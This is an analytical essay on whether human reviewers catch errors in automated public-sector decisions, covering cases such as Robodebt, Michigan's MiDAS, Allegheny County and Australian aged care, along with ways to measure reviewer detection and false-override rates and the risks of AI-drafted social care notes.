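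### The Ombudsman's findings

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In his report, published on 26 October, he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that the department had not complied with either of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. Public information did not properly explain how answers became results. Anderson welcomed the information released about the algorithm in October but said it was not yet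 clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

According to Aged Care Guide, it emerged at Senate estimates that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments in its response to the Ombudsman. Anderson explained that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, which reconciles the two accounts.

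The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but without clinical testing this can't be read as an error rate. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint he received, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. This single complaint doesn't show how common such cases are.

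Figures from internal reviews are suggestive but have the same limitation. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, or 59% of the 224 they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so the share of all results that are wrong could be much lower. Some people may also have accepted a level that was too low because they didn't know they had 28 days to object.

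Of Anderson's ten recommendations, the most important for sign-off is that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. This would work only if the delegates and assessors were competent to judge, but UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The department should verify their qualifications before it gives them the power.

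### The review route due in January 2027

The department "noted" the recommendation to change the law but did not agree to it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government had announced this process on 16 October, ten days before the report came out, and expects it to begin in January 2027. If assessors think a result is wrong, they will be able to refer it to the department, but only in exceptional circumstances. Anderson doubts the process will be enough.

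He has good reason, because an ordinary error of one level may cost someone thousands of dollars a year without looking exceptional. The official who decides the referral will also know the person only from the file, unless the department arranges another interview. Whether the route works will depend on how the department defines "exceptional", what happens to the person's care while they wait, and whether the official can award a different level when every recorded answer is correct, since applying the same rules to the same answers will give the same result.

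A Senate committee has since gone further than the government. Its interim report on Support at Home makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow a human override at the point of assessment. This would let the interviewer correct the result before the family received it. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

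The private member's bill that has passed the Senate would make much of this change. According to HelloCare (2026), it would let assessors vary the result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. Aged Care Insite reports that the government moved to shut down debate on the bill in the lower house. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. To fill the gap that the Ombudsman left, the reviewers will need clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, and then compare those assessments with the results.

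### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They had the authority to investigate, and could presumably have cleared a family, but they didn't know what they were supposed to check for.

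An official in that position can only search the whole file for anything wrong. Suppose a mother's file contains a childcare contract, eleven monthly invoices and a gap for August. If the official knew that a jump in her claimed hours had led to the high score, he could ask about it and learn that she had changed jobs. Without that information, he is likely to notice the missing invoice, and the high score makes an ordinary gap look suspicious. Such gaps could be ruinous, because for years the authority demanded that parents repay the entire benefit over small faults.

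The missing reasons also hid a fault in the model. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who saw "not a Dutch national" among the reasons for a flag could have objected, or at least disregarded that reason. Reviewing individual files would not have revealed the problem, since each family might look like a normal candidate for a check.

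Giving reasons is harder with machine learning than with fixed rules, because a score may depend on many factors in combination and a short list of reasons is only an approximation. The reviewer needs to know this, or may treat the listed reasons as findings. But even an approximate list gives the reviewer something specific to check, and can reveal a factor that should never have been in the model.

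### When it is easier to accept than to reject

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the newspaper, officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accepted one clicked a button without explaining why. The Home Office said that a person reviewed every recommendation.

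Both accounts can be true, but the design makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. Suppose an official handles 80 cases a day. Once she has read the file, accepting takes ten seconds and rejecting takes four minutes. If she rejects 20 recommendations instead of two, her day becomes 69 minutes longer. She may start to accept doubtful recommendations without meaning to be careless, particularly if her manager counts completed cases.

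It is sensible to ask her to explain rejections because developers can use the explanations to find faults in the tool. The aged-care software also asks for reasons for rejections. But an authority that collects reasons only for rejections has no evidence of how officials decided to accept the rest, which are usually the great majority. If a person challenges one of those decisions, the authority can show only that an official clicked to accept it, and when.

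### How many people a proper check needs

The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes the Robodebt Royal Commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm the scheme did. Restoring that element would have been expensive. At its peak in 2016, the scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. Spending 30 minutes checking each one would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time staff working 37 hours each.

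| Time for each check | Hours a week for 20,000 notices | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 667 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 3,333 | 90 |
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | 270 |

The real number would be higher, because these figures assume that reviewers take no leave and spend all their working hours on checks. If each reviewer is away for eight weeks of the year and spends a fifth of their remaining hours on training and other duties, the agency needs about 400 people for the 30-minute check.

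A manager may be tempted by the 18 reviewers in the first row. A 30-minute check of an income debt might divide up like this:

- four minutes to read the notice and the recipient's explanation;
- four minutes to compare the employer's dates with the date the person said the job ended;
- eight minutes to add up the payslips and compare them with the annual total;
- nine minutes to phone the recipient about anything that doesn't fit;
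- five minutes to record the result and the reasons.

In two minutes, a reviewer can confirm that the letter has the right name and that its total matches the one on the screen. They don't have time to read the payslips or take any other step that could expose the error, so they would approve the false debt of $6,793.80 against the woman who earned all her wages before she went on benefit.

Even 30 minutes is enough only if the payslips are already in the file. If they aren't, the reviewer has to request them and return to the case when they arrive, perhaps weeks later. The agency therefore needs a way to put a case on hold without sending the notice or counting the delay against the reviewer.

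An agency with 90 reviewers can do about 6,660 half-hour checks a week, so it should send about that many notices or find a lawful way to close simple cases without one. If it sends 20,000, each reviewer will have ten minutes per case, whatever the procedure manual requires. An auditor can work this out in an afternoon by dividing the reviewers' available hours by the number of approvals, and can then check the system's time stamps to see whether reviewers opened the evidence.

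### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. When the software found a discrepancy, for example between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could record fraud automatically. Many of the messages went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment.

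The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. That is roughly 34,000 false findings without staff and 10,000 with them.

Staff involvement may not explain the halved error rate. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from a phone call to a click.

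The figures also leave out every case in which staff found no fraud. Suppose the software refers 100 people to a reviewer and 85 of them are innocent. If she confirms all 15 real frauds and wrongly confirms 12 others, 44% of her 27 fraud findings will be wrong, even though she has cleared 73 of the 85 innocent people. But if 44 of the 100 people are innocent and she confirms every case, 44% of her findings will also be wrong, and she will have cleared nobody. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers help has to keep records of the cases they reject as well as those they confirm.

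Staff involvement, whatever it amounted to, did not prevent some 10,000 people from being falsely accused of fraud. A 44% error rate is far too high for a finding that carries a fourfold penalty. Part of the reason may be that, as with Robodebt's letters, reviewers could infer very little from a person's failure to reply.

### Designing the review screen

An agency should start by having a lawyer identify the legal provision that allows each result a reviewer can choose. It should then check that reviewers can choose every result the law allows. The first check would have caught the aged-care override, which assessors could select but could not lawfully use to change a home support level. The second would have caught the missing choice in the Australian benefit cancellations. Reviewers also need an option to ask for more evidence. Otherwise, when a file is incomplete, they will have to guess.

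An agency must also choose whether to show the reviewer the recommendation before or after they form a view. Someone who has already read "refuse" may look for reasons to refuse, and experiments on reviewers give reason to take this risk seriously. For adverse or discretionary decisions, the reviewer should therefore see the evidence first and give a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. They can still change their mind, and the system should record both answers. This takes longer, so for simple payments an agency might ask the reviewer only for the fact most likely to be wrong, such as the date a job ended, before showing the calculated amount.

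A risk flag can't work quite this way, because the reviewer knows the case is in the queue for a reason. The agency can reduce this effect by adding some randomly chosen cases to the queue. The reviewer should examine the file first, then see what raised the score and check that point.

Reviewers should have to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation, and both should take about the same effort. Reviewers given a blank box will soon just write "agree". It is better to ask them something they can answer only from the file, such as "Which document shows what this person earned in each fortnight?" If answering takes 30 seconds, 20,000 cases a week will take 167 hours, or between four and five full-time staff. That is a small addition to the 270 who do the checking, and the answers give the agency evidence for the decisions it is most likely to have to defend.

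Each figure or statement on the screen should link to the right page of its source document. A reviewer who needs four minutes and two passwords to find a payslip has less time to read it. The screen should also list what is missing. In the false debt example, the reviewer would learn more from a line stating "no payslips on file for 13 fortnights" than from the calculation.

The agency should require a second signature for the most severe outcomes, such as a fraud finding, a cancelled payment or a large cut in care. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's answer, since otherwise each may rely on the other to do the work. If each misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 9%. Their mistakes will often be related, however, because both are reading the same incomplete file. The second reviewer should therefore be able to contact the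 person or get new evidence. If 5% of the 20,000 weekly cases need a second half-hour check, that adds 500 hours a week, or between 13 and 14 staff. When the two reviewers disagree, the payment should continue until a more senior official settles the case.

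## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An agency that gives its reviewers the evidence, half an hour for each case and the power to change the result still needs two measures to know whether they catch mistakes. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false override rate can introduce many errors.

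Suppose software produces 10,000 benefit calculations, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers check them all. If the reviewers correct 40% of the wrong ones, 300 errors remain. If they also wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 correct calculations, they add 285 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 585. If they wrongly change only 1%, they add 95 errors, and the total falls to 395.

Review breaks even when the new errors equal the corrections. Here that happens at 200 ÷ 9,500, or a false override rate of about 2.1%. In general, if *p* is the software's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only if:

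*f* < (*p* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

The limit becomes much stricter as the software improves. This table keeps the detection rate at 40%:

| Software's error rate | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Corrected by reviewers | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% |

Suppose a team of reviewers corrects 40% of the software's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the team will correct 200 errors and create 95 in every 10,000 outputs. If the developers then cut the software's error rate to 1%, the same team, working at the same rates, will correct 40 errors and create 99. The agency should therefore measure its reviewers again after every major change to the software.

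These sums count every error equally. If each of the 200 corrections removes a false debt of $1,000, and each of the 285 new errors underpays someone by $20, the reviewers have prevented $200,000 of harm and caused $5,700. The agency should keep the reviewers, even though the number of errors has gone up, and try to reduce the small mistakes. It can see this only if it records the size and direction of each error.

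### Recent experiments with professionals

Professionals sometimes abandon a correct judgement when a machine contradicts it. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, and the important question was whether it was above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a right answer in the other 38.

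*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. An agency needs to know how often experts gave way when they were right and the AI was wrong. If there were 100 assessments of that kind, for example, the rate would be 38%. Under time pressure, experts gave way no more often, but their mistakes were larger when they did. These results are only descriptive because the researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical tests.

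The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would reject discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

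Of the participants, 460 worked alone and 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants any less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They didn't follow either AI very often. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI.

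The generic AI still affected who got the job or the loan. Participants working alone tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants rejected a lot of useful advice and still let the discrimination through, so an agency can't assume that reviewers who often reject advice are filtering out the bad advice.

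Participants also had little to check the advice against, because they saw only six characteristics for each applicant and had no file to read or anyone to phone. In interviews afterwards, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice, and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

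In a University of Washington experiment, participants' choices of job candidates mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled race. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

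### Trials of language-model advice

Advice from language models can make public-service staff much more accurate. In a randomised experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind their clients might ask. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. Others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. When the suggestions were 96–100% accurate, caseworkers got about 76% right, 27 percentage points more than those without a chatbot.

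That is a large gain, but the suggestions alone would have scored at least 96%. The caseworkers got about 24% of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's mistakes can explain at most four percentage points of that. So on at least roughly a fifth of the questions, caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and still gave a wrong answer. A false override rate that high would make reviewing good software harmful. The caseworkers are hard to blame, because they could not know whether they had been given the 53% chatbot or the 100% one. An agency that has tested its software should tell reviewers how often the software is wrong and on which kinds of case.

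Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and 14-week pilot of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers. Accuracy rose by 40% on average, with the biggest gains on the hardest cases, but staff tended to use the chatbot less over time. Results from the first month may therefore not show how reviewers behave by the fourth month.

AI can also help the reviewer check a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test of this on default judgments, which are court orders against people who have not responded to a claim. Robodebt recipients who never answered their letters were in a similar position. The reviewer must check whether the request for an order meets each of several requirements, and a tool called the Default Assistant points to the relevant text.

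Across 204 paired comparisons, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time spent on each requirement by more than 25%. In one category of major errors, correct rejections rose by 33 points, without a general increase in wrong rejections or acceptances. This is one test of one tool, but it suggests that an agency may gain more from software that finds the evidence than from software that proposes the answer.

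### The wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence from a working public service on whether reviewers catch errors. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm, such as a child being removed from home. A score of 18 or more for removal risk triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

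Some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of information about the family. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the model should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 referrals. They left out cases where the worker had no choice, such as those the law required the county to investigate.

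Workers did use the tool. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But they were less likely to follow the flag when it was a mistake, screening in 57% of those cases compared with 66% of all flagged cases. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

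Investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Of the screened-in cases in that range, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

The workers probably didn't need to notice that anything was wrong with the software, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether workers hired afterwards would do as well. An agency should therefore test its newer reviewers separately.

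The figures are encouraging, but workers still acted on 57% of the mistaken flags, which is a lot. The 43% they screened out is not a detection rate, because what the caller said could justify an investigation even when the score was wrong. The corrected score is itself only a prediction. The researchers could not ethically assign wrong scores at random, so some unrecorded difference between the cases may explain part of the result. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

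### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most of the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

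His evidence includes studies of public officials. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from risk assessments, but many did so to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. Some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not remove automation bias, and explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more.

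Green then argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check reassures the public about software that an agency should never have used. He is particularly sceptical of rules that treat frequent overrides as a sign of quality. He says that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must constantly correct it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He proposes replacing individual oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

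Some later work supports him. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study did not stop discrimination, even after a warning. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in a mock crime-prediction system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools.

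The experiment with Dutch police also found that officers followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, rather than trusting the system blindly. This can protect people from a bad recommendation if the officer's intuition is good, but it also means that a prejudiced officer won't follow a fair recommendation that conflicts with their prejudice.

Two earlier experiments on judging teachers found a similar pattern. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Selective use of advice is harder to detect than automation bias because the reviewer's overall rate of agreement can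 look normal. To detect it, an agency has to compare how often reviewers accept the same kind of recommendation for different groups.

The Allegheny study is the clearest exception to Green's argument, and he acknowledges it. Together with the default judgment test, it shows that people can catch errors when they have good evidence of their own. Green is right that a law requiring a reviewer is no evidence that the reviewer catches errors. But review can work, and his own proposal allows human checks that an agency has tested.

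### Why the studies disagree

Many of the studies that found automation bias used people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and asked them to do things like predict whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias.

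This should make agencies cautious about applying results from online volunteers to trained officials. But an official with 80 cases to finish by five o'clock also gains nothing by working slowly, and may come to behave more like the Mechanical Turk workers than the experts.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of task lead people to rely too much on a machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that most research on automation bias had involved diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while algorithm aversion had appeared mostly in predictions about the future. The 2025 survey found automation bias mainly in prediction tasks, and suggested that people rely on the machine because these tasks are difficult. The kind of task may matter less than whether the reviewer has an independent way to check the answer. Allegheny's workers were making predictions but had the call and the records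 to check against, while the Joint Research Centre's participants had only the six characteristics that the AI had already graded.

The studies also measured different things. The Los Angeles experiment measured how many answers were right, the tumour study measured changes of mind, and the Joint Research Centre measured who was chosen. A reviewer could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, good advice can raise the number of right answers even if reviewers accept every wrong suggestion.

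A particular benefits office therefore cannot take its detection rate from any of these studies. Walter (2023) recommends using human overseers only with proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. For an agency, that means testing its own reviewers on its own cases.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to put known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers catch. A senior official takes a closed case with an established answer, removes the details that identify the person and introduces one error. In a debt case, the official might change the date a job ended or swap in another person's payslip. Reviewers should not be able to tell the case from a real one, and the system must stop it before it produces a letter, a payment or a debt.

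The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter in that service. At least some should be faults in the rule, such as a debt that rests only on averaged income and has correct arithmetic. Every error must be one that a reviewer could find by following the procedure, including a phone call if the procedure allows one. If no reviewer could have found it, the test has measured the file and not the reviewer. (That is still worth knowing, but the agency should count it separately.)

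Planted errors should be rare. A reviewer who finds an error in every fourth file will start to look harder, and the measured catch rate will be higher than usual. One planted case for every 50 real ones is a reasonable start. Managers should tell staff that tests take place but not when, and should use the results to fix the process before they use them to judge individuals. Otherwise reviewers may protect themselves by overriding anything doubtful, which raises the false override rate.

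Small tests measure detection rates very imprecisely. If reviewers catch eight of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 19% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, it runs from about 30% to 50%. At one planted case per 50 real ones, the agency would need 5,000 real cases to plant 100 errors. The 90 reviewers do 6,660 half-hour checks a week, so this would take them less than a week.

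The false override rate needs a larger test because small differences in it matter. The agency can plant cases that it knows are correct and count how many the reviewers change. If they change two of 200, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the agency can't tell whether it is below the 2.1% break-even point. If they change ten of 1,000, the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the agency can be fairly confident that its reviewers are reducing the number of errors.

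### Checking real cases twice

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch mistakes that somebody has thought of. Staff at the Australian agencies would not have planted a benefit cancellation that lacked a discretionary decision, because they did not know the law required one. To find unexpected errors, an agency needs a second person to review a random sample of real cases using the evidence and the Act, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's answer. A more senior official then settles any disagreement.

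The agency can save effort by sampling the overridden and accepted cases separately. Take the example with 10,000 calculations and a 3% false override rate. The reviewers changed 485 outputs and accepted 9,515, but the agency does not yet know which of those choices were right. It checks 200 of the overrides and finds that 118 replaced a correct result. It also checks 500 of the acceptances and finds 16 errors. It can then scale up:

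- Wrong overrides: 118 ÷ 200 × 485 = about 286
- Errors caught: 485 − 286 = about 199
- Errors missed: 16 ÷ 500 × 9,515 = about 304
- Detection rate: 199 ÷ (199 + 304) = about 40%

The sample's estimate matches the true detection rate and took 700 checks instead of 10,000. The estimate is imprecise, though, because it depends heavily on the 16 missed errors. With chance variation in that number alone, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 53%.

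Comparing two independent reviews of the same batch can also indicate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's errors, so she probably caught about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 100. Together they found 70 different errors, so about 30 remain. This works only if what one reviewer misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true number left will be higher.

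Some decisions, such as care budgets, have no agreed right answer to compare with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people can also disagree about what a fair result is, and that the accepted answer may change over time, which makes it hard to prove that a machine has unduly influenced someone. The paper describes expert testimony as the only viable method for now. An agency can have three experienced planners set a budget independently and treat a result as wrong only if it falls outside the range they consider reasonable. It should also record how far apart the three budgets are, because a wide range shows that the agency's standard is unclear.

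### What a clean sample proves

A batch of cases can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If a checker examines 150 randomly chosen cases and all are correct, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of drawing 150 correct cases in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 150, which is just under 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, in this case 3 ÷ 150, or 2%. In a batch of 10,000 decisions, an error rate just below that limit would mean almost 200 wrong decisions.

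| To show that the error rate is below | Random cases needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the checker finds one error among 150 cases, the upper limit rises to about 3.1%. The agency should not then replace that case with another and report that the sample had no errors.

The calculation also assumes that the checker never misses an error. If the checker catches only 40% of errors, as the reviewers do, a clean sample of 150 shows only that the rate of errors the checker would notice is below 2%. The true rate could be almost 5%. An agency that uses ordinary reviewers to audit other reviewers can easily make this mistake. It should give auditors more time and better evidence, and plant a few errors in their sample too.

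The sample must be random, not limited to cases that are easiest to retrieve or whose files are complete. Even a random sample may be too small to reveal much about a minority. If homeless claimants make up 4% of the caseload, a sample of 150 will include about six of them, and six correct decisions would be weak evidence about the rest of the group. The agency would need a separate sample of 150 homeless claimants to set the same 2% limit for that group.

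### Misleading figures from live cases

Managers are likely to look first at the figures that case management systems produce automatically, such as the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change. In the example with 585 remaining errors, reviewers overrode 485 of the 10,000 outputs, or 4.85%. Suppose a second team also overrides 485, but catches 450 of the 500 wrong outputs and wrongly changes only 35 correct ones. It leaves 50 errors uncorrected and adds 35, for a total of 85. The first team leaves almost seven times as many errors as the second, although both have the same override rate.

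A low override rate may mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking its results. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If it halves a week after managers introduce a new target, someone should check a sample of that week's work. An agency should never set a target for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by changing correct results.

The average time per case can also hide how reviewers divide their time. The officer who approves 60 cases an hour might spend 12 seconds on each of 50 cases and five minutes on each of the other ten, which still averages one minute per case. The agency should therefore look at the full distribution of times.

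Long review times do not prove careful work either, since the recorded time may include a lunch break or a search for a password. In the default judgment test, reviewers became both faster and more accurate. Review times are most useful for finding cases where the reviewer spent too little time to have done a real review.

The share of appeals that succeed is even harder to interpret, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 60 people appeal and 30 win, a success rate of 50%. The next year the agency makes the appeal form longer, and only 20 people with strong cases appeal. If 14 of them win, the rate rises to 70%, even though the decisions may be no worse. The number of successful appeals has more than halved, which a manager could present as an improvement.

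A low success rate can be just as misleading if, as in the South African grant scheme, appellants cannot submit new evidence. And an appeal can succeed because of a document that nobody could have obtained earlier, in which case the reviewer did nothing wrong. To learn from appeals, the agency should sort the successful ones by cause:

- the reviewer overlooked evidence already in the file;
- the reviewer could have obtained the missing evidence but did not;
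- the evidence became available only after the decision;
- the rule or the reviewer's understanding of the law was wrong.

The first two kinds are detection failures, and the agency can use them to design its next planted errors. If it finds even one case of the fourth kind, it should search for every other case decided under the same rule, because the people in those cases may not have appealed.

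## Checking an AI-drafted case or care record

An agency can test its reviewers by planting a wrong date in a benefit file, because the correct date is known. A note of a home visit is harder to check, since its only source may be a conversation that has already ended. AI transcription tools now draft many of these notes in British social work. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 authorities have such a tool.

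### From the visit to the file

Suppose a social worker has to assess what care Joan, who is 81, needs. He spends an hour with her and her daughter Carol, who looks after her. He explains the tool, asks both women if he may record them, and puts his phone on the table.

A social worker who takes out a recorder may have to put it away again. CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar transcript from a Scottish centre for children's care, includes accounts of children who were uneasy about a recorder because of bad experiences in police interviews. Some social workers said they would not use one with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia.

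If the women agree, the software transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers. It may mishear an accent or miss a sentence when Joan and Carol talk at once. Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* reports that language models can also fill gaps and infer content where the sound is poor or there are long silences. A language model then summarises the transcript, often under the headings of the council's form. This saves retyping, but a heading such as "risk of self-harm" may lead the model to write something there even if nobody raised the subject.

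Errors can enter in the transcript or in the summary. If Joan said "I do take the white tablets" and the transcript has "I don't", a faithful summary of the transcript will be wrong. Comparing the summary with the transcript will not reveal the error, so the social worker has to listen to the recording.

He edits the draft, signs it off and copies it into the council's case system. Colleagues, a funding panel and perhaps a court will then rely on it, and Joan may ask to read it. The pasted text may not show that software wrote it. If the council later uses another tool to summarise Joan's file, any sentence the first tool invented will be part of the source, so a reviewer who checks the new summary against the file will find support for the invented claim.

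According to CASCAIDr (2026), an English advice organisation for care law, some social workers have an AI tool record and summarise the visit, while others use only the recording and write the report themselves. A third group never records anyone and dictates or types notes into the tool afterwards. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, one practitioner describes talking to the tool for 20 minutes about what people said and her own reasoning. It produces a draft in two minutes, and she says this at least halves the time an assessment takes, even with corrections.

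She does more of the thinking than someone who edits a summary of the raw conversation. But the visit isn't recorded, so if she forgets something Carol said, nobody can recover it.

### From author to editor

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of the tool as a Dictaphone and a typist. His staff must edit every note and take ownership of it. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* reports that researchers who study the same kind of tool in medicine compare it instead to another clinician in the room, who makes selections and brings in assumptions.

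Morgan's comparison to a typist suits the transcript, but the researchers' comparison suits the summary better. A two-page summary of an hour's talk leaves out most of what was said, and a typist doesn't choose what to leave out.

Writing a note from scratch also makes the social worker decide what mattered. Joan said she cooks every day, but the kitchen was cold and the fridge held one yoghurt. When he writes about her meals himself, he notices the conflict and rings Carol to ask about it. If he is instead editing an AI draft that says "Joan reports that she cooks daily", he remembers that she did say so and moves on without noticing the conflict, because the sentence is accurate.

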